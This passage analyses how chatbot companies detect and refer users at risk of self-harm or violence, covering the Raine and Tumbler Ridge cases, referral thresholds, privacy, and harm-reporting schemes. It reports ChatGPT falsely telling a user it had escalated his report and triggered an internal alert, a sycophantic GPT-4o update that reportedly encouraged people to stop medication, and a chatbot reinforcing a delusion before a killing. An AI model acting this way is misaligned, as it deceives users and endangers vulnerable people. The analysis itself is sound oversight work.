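Staff investigate a few cases with signs of serious real-world harm in more depth. They assess the overall risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. It describes its criteria as flexible, because a dangerous user may never state a target, a method and a time.

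The post leaves out the criteria themselves, the number of cases at each step, how long each step may take and who makes the final decision, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well the process works. Harrison Dupré points out in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI released the post while reporters were asking about new lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, yet did not mention that shooting or any other violence by a ChatGPT user.

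### Risk to oneself and risk to others

OpenAI has treated threats to others and self-harm differently. *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) explained that conversations in which users planned to harm others went to a small team of reviewers, who could ban accounts and might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing "the uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Instead, ChatGPT gave suicidal users sympathetic replies and a helpline number.

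There are good reasons for the distinction. The possible victim of an attack doesn't know about the conversation and can't protect themselves, while the chatbot can offer help directly to a suicidal user. That user would also be the one harmed by a breach of confidence, and a police visit can frighten or endanger someone in crisis. These reasons are weaker for a child, whose parents are responsible for their safety, and for someone too unwell to recognise the danger. Some people are a danger to both themselves and others. Harrison Dupré describes a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT supported his belief that she was trying to poison him.

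The distinction soon began to narrow. In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about a suicidal minor if the company couldn't reach the parents, though the policy was not final, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. That month OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and receive alerts. In May 2026 it added a similar feature for adults, Trusted Contact.

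| Whom OpenAI tells | What prompts it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Signs of distress | Local helplines, and advice to seek help from professionals or people they trust |
| A parent with a linked account | Possible signs of acute distress in a teenager, after human review | Only what they need to support the teenager's safety |
| A parent with a linked account, under a change announced in July 2026 | The teenager breaks the rules on violence | That this has happened |
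| A trusted contact | An adult's talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, after human review | That self-harm came up in a worrying way |
| Police | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others, after investigation | Not specified in the published process |

Moon (2026) reported the July change in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. Parents cannot read their teenager's conversations under any of these arrangements. OpenAI sends distress alerts by email, text message and phone notification, so a parent who misses one may see another. Even so, some alerts never reached parents, according to the October 2026 report.

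OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the adult version in more detail. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT first warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the team agrees the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason, a suggestion to check in and a link to expert guidance, but no part of the chat.

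OpenAI's staff now review some conversations about self-harm, and people close to the user may hear about them. OpenAI's April 2026 post still mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. Under these published rules, an adult who has not named a trusted contact still gets only helplines and encouragement, however serious the danger.

### Adam Raine: flags without a reviewer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's software tracked his decline as it happened.

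According to the parents, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image their son sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user between conversations, had recorded his age. But the system scored his last photograph, which showed the means he used a few hours later, at 0% for self-harm.

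The parents say that OpenAI's systems never ended any of his conversations, even though ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules. Until May 2024, they say, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but it then told the model to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead.

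The flag counts need some caution because they are based on scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. OpenAI's systems may have produced the scores at the time, which would show that the company had a warning in its records before he died. Or someone may have produced them later from the saved messages, which would still show that OpenAI's tools could have found him.

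If the allegations are right, detection mostly worked but led to no useful action. In August 2025, OpenAI described human review only for users who threatened others. If it followed the same practice that spring, even a hundred strong flags for self-harm would not have led anyone to read Adam's conversations. A rule that counted flags per account, rather than judging each message separately, might have identified him by early 2025. The number of other accounts it would have identified is unknown, and a small team could not have read them all.

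On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in its post *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" in long conversations. A chatbot might correctly suggest a helpline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that it had failed to block some content because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was. The parents allege this kind of error in the handling of the last photograph.

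OpenAI contests the suit. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that a full reading of the chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Claims Journal (2025) reported. He had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

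OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selective parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

ChatGPT responded to signs of danger from the same boy at least 100 times by suggesting that he seek help. This supports OpenAI's argument that the chatbot didn't ignore him, but a school counsellor who had given a pupil a helpline number that often would surely have called his parents. OpenAI had no system for alerting parents about self-harm until five months after the boy's death, and the alerts it then introduced require a parent to have linked an account.

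### Tumbler Ridge: a reviewer without a referral

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

Some of what happened in between is undisputed. OpenAI's staff reviewed the account. The company considered telling the police, but decided against it and closed the account. She opened a second one. OpenAI approached the police after the shooting, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), and says it did not know about the second account until then.

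The rest comes mainly from lawsuits and reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. The families allege that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to Claims Journal (2026). They also allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force. The newer complaints allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships, overruled the investigators, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

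OpenAI says the activity did not meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the Raines, quotes this wording. OpenAI also told the *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, that referring users to police too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

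The word "imminent" is the difficulty, because even a clear plan for an attack eight months away could have failed the test in June 2025. The test makes more sense when a company keeps monitoring the user, because it can refer them once the danger gets closer. OpenAI instead closed the account, and lost track of the user when she opened another. A ban can protect the company's product but leave other people at risk from the user. When investigators believe a threat is credible but not imminent, they should at least decide who will keep monitoring the user after the ban.

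It is harder to judge whether the decision was unreasonable on the evidence at the time. The *Wall Street Journal* described the flagged material as graphic descriptions of gun violence, according to Harrison Dupré. The lawsuits call it attack planning, and Government of British Columbia (2026) refers to "explicit, flagged threats". The difference matters because far more people write graphic descriptions of violence than make explicit threats. The messages themselves have never become public. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for them.

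In April 2026, Altman apologised to the community, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Within days, OpenAI published a post on community safety with firmer wording than it had used in August 2025. OpenAI now says it "notifies" the police, rather than that it "may refer" a case, and the harm no longer has to be "serious physical" harm. The risk must still be imminent, but the user doesn't need to have spelled out a plan. OpenAI also says it takes steps to detect banned users who return.

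*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes further changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. It would also be able to end a chat with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person. Ending the chat limits what the person can get from ChatGPT, but the company may also lose its best chance of learning what they plan to do.

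British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that reviewers recommended a referral to the RCMP and management refused. Its lawyers wrote in the complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Weichel. They also allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while its protections were "inadequate and unenforced". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants damages to cover its costs and a court order that would make OpenAI change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

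No court had tested these allegations when the province filed its suit. The claim that a call to the police could have prevented the shooting also depends on how they would have responded. OpenAI has raised that issue in asking the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that the case should be tried in British Columbia because it involves the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The province sued in California because OpenAI made the decision not to call the police there.

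### A referral in Brazil, and half a conversation

In 2026, Brazilian authorities arrested a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo state because of information from OpenAI. The company had passed it to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Investigators accused the man of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Rijo relays this account from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, so the details are third-hand.

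The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators lacked evidence that could help either side. The replies might show that he was writing a story with ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had proposed the plan and he had gone along with it, or that it had repeatedly challenged him and he had persisted. Users and chatbots often develop ideas together, as in Anthropic's study of disempowerment, so one side of a conversation can give a misleading impression of how an idea developed.

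The privacy argument for sending the police as little as possible doesn't justify sending the man's messages without the chatbot's replies, since his messages are the more private half of the conversation. The replies might embarrass the company, so it shouldn't decide alone to leave them out. A better practice would be to send the full exchange around each flagged message, with a note of what the reviewers read and left out, and to preserve the rest for a court.

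OpenAI links to the Brazilian case to support its claim that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. The referral may well have protected a child, but the arrest shows only that the police took the information seriously, and the accused man still disputes what he meant.

### What other companies do

Anthropic has also reported users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a critical commentary by a business consultant, draws on press reports of two cases. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and by early September he had not been arrested or charged.

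Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and the company's reviewers read them and reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

Both threats were explicit enough that most people would probably want someone to check them. Brinsa objects to the process, because Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or by what threshold. Speed is a concern in the San Francisco case, where more than three days passed between the message and the call. It isn't clear when a person at Anthropic first read the message, so the delay could have come from the software, the reviewers or the decision to call.

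Google's general policy on government requests allows it to give an agency information that could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and lists suicide prevention as an example. Unlike OpenAI's, the policy doesn't distinguish danger to oneself from danger to others, but it covers all of Google's services and wasn't written for chatbots. In October 2025, Meta announced controls that would let parents see the topics their teenagers discuss with its AI characters. Character.AI's parental feature, introduced earlier that year, sends parents a weekly summary of how long their teenager spends with each character, but not the content of the chats. That November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

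A weekly summary helps parents notice heavy use, but it doesn't replace an alert. A parent might learn from Sunday's summary that a child spent 20 hours with one character, but not that the child wrote about suicide on Tuesday.

### Where to set the threshold

The reviewers' decision depends on how likely the danger is and on how much good or harm a referral would do. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a user will carry out an attack if nobody steps in. *B* is the expected benefit of referring someone who would, *C* is the harm of a needless police visit, and *D* is the trust lost among other users with every referral. A referral does more good than harm when

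*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C* + *D*

which means that the company should refer a user when *p* is greater than (*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*).

In an invented example where the benefit is 99 times the harm of a needless visit and nobody loses trust, the threshold is 1%. If each referral also does four times as much harm through lost trust as a needless visit does directly, the threshold rises to 5%. The benefit also depends on how many attacks the police would prevent. If they would prevent only half, *B* is half as large and the original 1% threshold becomes about 2%.

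People will weigh the harms differently, but almost anyone who puts a high value on a life will get a threshold well below 50%. A company that refers only users who will probably attack is therefore referring too few, unless it thinks needless visits or lost trust do enormous harm. With a threshold that low, most referrals could be false alarms even under a sensible policy. Critics and companies shouldn't judge the threshold by a single police visit to an innocent person or a single arrest.

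When a user may be suicidal, whom the company tells matters as much as how likely the user is to die. Altman has suggested that as many as 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Both numbers are rough, but together they suggest that at most about 1 in 800 of those users, or 0.125%, would die. Sending the police to all of them would mean at least 800 visits for each person who would die that week. To reach a threshold of 1%, reviewers would need to identify a group with at least eight times the average risk.

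An unnecessary message to a friend does much less damage than an unnecessary police visit. If it did a tenth of the harm, and a message did just as much good when needed, the threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. That is slightly below the average risk among users who show explicit signs of planning or intent, so it would be worth telling a trusted contact about almost all of them. In practice, contacts might start ignoring frequent messages, and users might remove their contacts. But the comparison supports using a lower threshold for family and friends than for the police, which a company can't do if it has only one level of "serious".

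A company is also more likely to learn about its false alarms than its missed cases. A person whom the police visit by mistake can complain or speak to a reporter, but if a reviewer dismisses a flag, the company may never hear that the user later died. If managers adjust the threshold in response to complaints, they will tend to raise it until a disaster makes the news, then lower it sharply. Following up on a random sample of dismissed cases would give them better evidence for setting the threshold, but it would intrude further into the lives of people who had probably done nothing wrong.

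### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, as Sophie Rottenberg did. If users know that a stranger may read their messages and call someone, some will stop writing about these things or disguise them. The company will then miss the warning signs, and these users will lose what may be the only place where they feel able to talk. Nobody knows how many people would react this way, but they are likely to include those with the most reason to fear the police.

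The objection also applies to people whose conversations no reviewer reads, because software has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few dangerous ones, even when a user has given no grounds for suspicion. A private company then uses flexible, unpublished criteria to make decisions that can lead to an arrest. Users can appeal against a ban, but if the police have already visited them, an appeal can't undo that.

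Referrals can also cross borders. When OpenAI first described them in 2025, a reporter for the German technology site heise online asked whether the company scanned every chat and which country's police it would tell. *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* points out that OpenAI would need to know a user's location to tell the local police. In the Brazilian case, the referral went through the FBI and a foreign ministry of justice. The same route could lead to a government that treats political dissent as a threat of violence, and OpenAI's April post doesn't explain how the company would handle such a country.

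OpenAI replies, in part, that it limits the intrusion because its reviewers work in secure systems with restricted access and a duty of confidentiality, and only a small share of cases go further. Supporters of referral can add that a company that already stores conversations cannot offer complete privacy, and that a threatened child has a stronger claim to protection than a user has to secrecy. This is a convincing argument for reviewing credible threats against others, but it doesn't answer the complaint about unpublished criteria. A company could keep its detection methods secret and still publish its criteria for calling the police, the rank of the person who decides and the share of referrals that proved mistaken.

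For suicide risk, it is better to ask users in advance whom to tell. A user who names a trusted contact while well has agreed to the alert and chosen who receives it, and can withdraw at any time. ChatGPT also warns the user before it alerts the contact, so the user has a chance to speak to them first. This addresses most of the privacy objection, because the user chose the contact, who learns only that there is reason to worry.

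Consent in advance still doesn't cover every case. People with nobody to name can't use the feature, and they may be the most isolated. A person losing touch with reality may remove a contact they have begun to suspect. The contact could also be part of the problem, such as a violent partner. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to agree to an alert. Teenagers share the choice with their parents, and a teenager afraid of a parent's reaction may use an account the parent doesn't know about.

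A company could reduce the first gap by inviting every adult to choose a contact at sign-up, instead of leaving the feature in the settings, and by letting people without a contact choose a crisis service. It could also let users decide, while they are well, whether a contact can be removed immediately or only after a day's delay. Some users would dislike the delay, but it would be optional, and it would keep the contact in place during the hours when a person in crisis is most likely to remove a friend who has agreed to help.

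## Collecting reports from users, families and clinicians

A friend, parent or doctor may know whether a user went into hospital, lost a job or died, which a company's reviewers can't see in the log. People also notice faults that software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure doesn't apply to suicides or delusions, but a company's monitoring software is less likely to detect harm that happens offline than a fault in a cloud service.

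### Where people can report a harm

| Channel | Who reports | What it records | Must the company answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | The user | A thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply | No |
| Company report form or support request | Usually the user | A description, often with the reply or conversation | Generally not |
| Press story | A journalist, usually with help from the user or family | An account of the case, sometimes with parts of the chat | No, though it may comment |
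| Lawsuit | The user or family, through lawyers | Detailed allegations, often with parts of the chat | Yes, in court |
| Support group | Users, relatives and friends | Answers to the group's own questions | No |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Mostly news articles, which editors check and group by incident | No |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Nobody directly, since software collects news stories | Groups of articles that AI has sorted and summarised | No |

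Banks have less freedom than AI companies to ignore complaints. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint it receives about a bank to that bank, which must respond, as Dai, Raji and colleagues explain in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026). For harms in general, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that official reporting systems typically require reports from businesses, while reporting by the public is voluntary. California has a state channel for reporting "critical safety incidents" at the largest AI developers, but the legal definition of these incidents is about catastrophes and loss of control rather than harms such as one user's suicide.

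Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, has used most of the channels in the table. Fortune (2025) reported that he spent about three weeks in 2025 in a delusional spiral with ChatGPT and got out of it with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. He tried to report the problem to OpenAI through ChatGPT. According to the technology news site Futurism, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI and, when he asked for proof, falsely claimed to have triggered a critical internal alert.

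Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole transcript, which is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. He told TechCrunch that he was "really concerned" by how OpenAI handled support for Brooks (TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*). Brooks later told his story to the *New York Times*, helped found a support group and sued OpenAI. Only the lawsuit (Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, 2025) obliged OpenAI to respond.

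A chatbot that can't file a report should tell the user so and link to a working form. The form should issue a receipt with a reference number, so that nobody mistakes a chatbot's reply for a filed report.

Lawyers hear about many more cases than they take to court. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026) reports an estimate by the lawyer Meetali Jain that around 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they attribute to chatbots, including suicide, self-harm, delusions and lost sleep. Lawsuits give more detail than most other reports, but lawyers choose cases partly for their chance of winning and present the facts that help their client.

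The best-known support group is the Human Line Project. Futurism reported that Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old from Quebec, founded it in the summer of 2025 after a loved one's spiral with ChatGPT ended in a court-ordered hospital stay of several weeks. By January 2026 the group had around 200 members, some recovering from their own spirals and others worried about a relative or friend, according to the public radio station WAER (2026). NPR (2026) reported that many of their stories involve ChatGPT, but members have also described unsettling experiences with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

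### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to Dai and colleagues, users posted examples online, including some in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

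Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the trial users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

After the release, OpenAI watched usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see a problem, and that night they changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also mentions "internal signals", so user complaints were probably not its only evidence, but users were reporting a kind of failure that none of its tests measured.

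The GPT‑4o update included a new training signal from users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Anthropic's study of disempowerment found a similar bias in users' ratings. A company should therefore keep reports of harm separate from satisfaction ratings, because a few hundred frightening complaints can go unnoticed among millions of thumbs up.

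The complaints worked quickly partly because this fault was easy to see. It affected almost everyone, and people shared screenshots of the absurd flattery because they were funny. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing partners and relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National magazines covered these accounts, but no comparable action followed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that delusions are harder to fix than a bad update. They also suspect that thousands of reposts on Twitter looked like evidence of a general fault, while long personal stories on Reddit looked like separate misfortunes. OpenAI did not publish its estimates of psychosis and mania among users until that October.

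### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a more deliberate way of turning complaints into evidence, which they call *aggregated individual reporting*. It involves a particular AI system, the people it affects, and an administrator who runs the scheme. The people affected can include users' relatives as well as users.

Under the scheme, people report specific experiences with the system. The administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and acts when they show certain patterns. In a hypothetical example from Dai and colleagues, OpenAI would collect transcripts and comments from ChatGPT users. If many of them showed dangerous sycophancy in a new model, OpenAI would restore the old one and investigate why its tests had missed the problem.

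Companies usually use an ordinary complaints inbox to answer individual complaints, not to find patterns across them. Support staff may answer 500 complaints one by one without noticing that 60 describe the same problem. The US complaints system for banks has a similar weakness. Customers get answers, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from the complaints as a whole, even though academics have found troubling patterns in them.

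By contrast, staff at the US system for reporting harmful events after vaccination focus on events that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and analysis of the reports later helped to show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner. A chatbot scheme could break down its reports by age, length of use and model version if its form collected them.

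How well a reporting scheme works depends heavily on who runs it. The company knows when it changed the model, can look up the conversations and can fix the fault, but it can also define the scheme narrowly or ignore what it finds. An outside body has more reason to publish bad news, but it may know only what people send in, and several outside projects have closed when funding ran out. For serious harms, it is probably best for an outside body to receive the reports and for the company to have a duty to answer them. Dai and colleagues found no reporting scheme for AI in mainstream use that met their definition.

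They concede that the reports are poor data. People who had a good or uneventful experience don't file one, some reporters may try to manipulate the results, and many people who were harmed will never hear of the scheme. The number of reports is therefore not a good measure of how common harm is, but even a few reports describing a new kind of failure can be useful.

### What 185 accounts of harm contained

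The Human Line Project's website form has produced the largest set of such accounts that researchers have examined in detail. The project gave Morrin and colleagues at King's College London 237 responses collected between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, after removing names and other identifying details. The researchers discarded 52 that were empty, duplicated, too thin or otherwise unsuitable, leaving 95 accounts from affected people and 90 from others, mostly close relatives and partners.

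Two clinicians read each account and coded features such as delusions or job loss as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. Another clinician settled disagreements. The published figures count only features coded as present.

| | Affected people (95) | Relatives, friends and others (90) | All accounts (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% | 55% |
| Social isolation | 31% | 84% | 57% |
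| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% | 33% |
| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Job loss | 14% | 20% | 17% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% | 32% |
| Recovery | 8% | 0% | 4% |

The median age was 35, and 68% of the accounts involved ChatGPT, which may only reflect its popularity.

Some of the differences between the columns come from the form. The version for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses, which is probably the main reason so few mentioned one. The combined figure of 32% therefore means very little. The relatives' version did have a direct question about isolation, which may have raised the 84%. It also included the question "What is your gender?" among questions about the affected person, so anyone analysing the answers would have to guess whose gender they referred to.

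Morrin and colleagues call their results "preliminary signal detection" and don't claim to show how common these harms are. The accounts came from people who had found a support group and wanted to report harm, and nobody knows how many others had similar experiences but didn't report them. The 21% hospital admission rate in this group therefore can't be assumed to hold for everyone with chatbot-related delusions, let alone for all heavy users.

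The accounts also can't show that chatbots caused the harm. People wrote them afterwards, when they already blamed the chatbot, and the researchers could not verify diagnoses. The researchers also had no comparison group of similar people who didn't use chatbots. Someone in the early stages of mania may start talking to a chatbot all night because of the illness.

The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. Of the 86 people who gave a date, most said the harm began between April and September 2025. The sycophantic update and a feature that let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats both came out in April. But chatbot use was also growing, as Morrin and colleagues point out. The form opened in August 2025 and the data end in February 2026, so there was less time to report harms that began in the winter. The reported start dates would probably have clustered somewhat in mid-2025 even if the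 risk had stayed the same all year.

The researchers disclose that two of them have received OpenAI funding for unrelated mental health research and that Brisson, a co-author, runs the Human Line Project. The clinicians at King's College coded the accounts independently of the Human Line Project.

### What public databases can answer

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor contain far more entries, on every kind of AI system. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, and editors review it before publication. Contributors get no reward. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. These submissions had led to 1,460 recorded incidents, while the OECD's software had found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

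Mengesha and colleagues tested how well such records can answer a precise question about self-harm. They asked in how many conversations per calendar year a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users came to it for support with them. They based the question on a template that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event to count and over what period. They then compared 2024 with 2025.

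A language model found two matching entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, both about individual suicides. It found 12 for 2025. Six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three described safety tests in which nobody was hurt. The other three were composite stories, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent.

The model also estimated how many harms each entry represented. The estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two composite stories. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that harm had grown at least 5,000-fold in a year.

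The researchers found eight matching entries in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Many of the duplicates arise because the OECD's software only groups articles within a four-day window. One suicide can become three incidents if the news covers the death in March, the family's lawsuit in August and then a court hearing.

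Mengesha and colleagues could use the databases to show that such cases exist and to set a minimum number, but not to answer the question, so they relied on their estimates from OpenAI's published rates. They estimated that 2.4 million of 4 million conversations were harmful in 2024, compared with 4 million of 12 million in 2025. By these estimates, the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. They classified the risk as "mitigating", meaning that more people face it but each conversation is less dangerous.

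That conclusion follows almost directly from two assumptions. The researchers applied the same weekly rate of suicidal conversations to both years, so the growth in those conversations comes from the growth in users. They also assumed that replies had improved as much as they did in OpenAI's own tests. Their simulation, which used rough guesses about the uncertainty, gave a weight of only 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to a worsening risk.

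*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that public databases rely on voluntary and mostly public information, so they usually lack the sensitive records that investigators need to find a cause. More news stories would not fix this. A typical entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits* (2026), has an AI-written summary covering self-harm, several lawsuits and worsened mental health. It identifies the people affected only as "consumers", so an investigator could not use it to trace a single conversation.

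### Designing a form that people can use

Most existing reporting forms suit security researchers better than bereaved parents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them, which had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's "Report Content" form, the most relevant to the harms described here, has 12 to 15 fields, six to nine of them compulsory, and does not allow anonymous reports.

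Longpre and colleagues built their own form, FLARE-AI, with up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. A few early yes-or-no questions determine which other fields appear. People filing a report can send it to several companies and databases at once. The researchers consulted 49 experts from AI companies, universities, security groups and similar organisations, but their list includes no patients' groups or medical bodies. A form for harm to individual users could use the same structure with simpler questions.

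| Part of the form | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Danger now | Is anyone at immediate risk? |
| Reporter | Are you the user, a relative or friend, a clinician or someone else? |
| Product | Which app or website was it, which account, and which model or version if you know? |
| Dates | When did heavy use begin, and when did the harm begin? Is each date exact, estimated or unknown? |
| What happened | What happened to the person? Separately, what did the chatbot write? |
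| Severity | Did any of these follow: death, danger of death, hospital admission, lasting disability, violence, sexual exploitation, arrest, or loss of a job, home or relationship? |
| The chat | May the company find and read the conversation? May it share it with independent researchers? |
| Other reports | Have you told another company, a lawyer, the police or a journalist? |
| Contact | May someone contact you, and how? |

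A reporting form needs to require only four answers: whether anyone is in danger, who is reporting, which product was involved and what happened. If someone is in danger, the form should show emergency numbers before asking anything else, and the report should go straight to a person on duty.

Few relatives will know the model version, but the company can work it out from the account and the date. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know how the person reached the model, because the same model may run on the company's website and in other firms' apps. "Which app was it?" is a better question for a parent than "Which access channel?".

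A report form needs more than a single box for each date. Sidhu and colleagues criticise the European Commission's template for serious incidents because it has a field for an end date without specifying whether this is when the fault ended or when the harm did. They mention the option of marking each date as known, estimated or unknown. This would suit reports of delusions, since a family may remember the date of the hospital admission but only the month when the problems began.

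Reporters should describe what happened and leave trained staff to grade its severity. A frightened parent may rate everything as critical, and a user who still believes a delusion may see it as a wonderful experience. The list in the table starts from the medical definition of seriousness and adds harms that definition omits.

The question about the chat is the most valuable, because a yes lets the company connect what the family knows about the outcome with its own record. It is also the hardest to get right, because adult users decide for themselves and a worried sister can't agree for her brother. The company could still exempt his conversation from routine deletion and have its safety staff check it for immediate danger, without telling her what it contains. After a death, the company would need proof of who may act for the estate. If the reporter says no, the company should still accept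 the report.

A form also has to stop people from uploading illegal material. Possessing or sending sexual images of children can be a crime even for someone trying to report them, yet few of the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined included guidance on this. FLARE-AI puts a question about such material near the beginning and directs the reporter to the appropriate authority.

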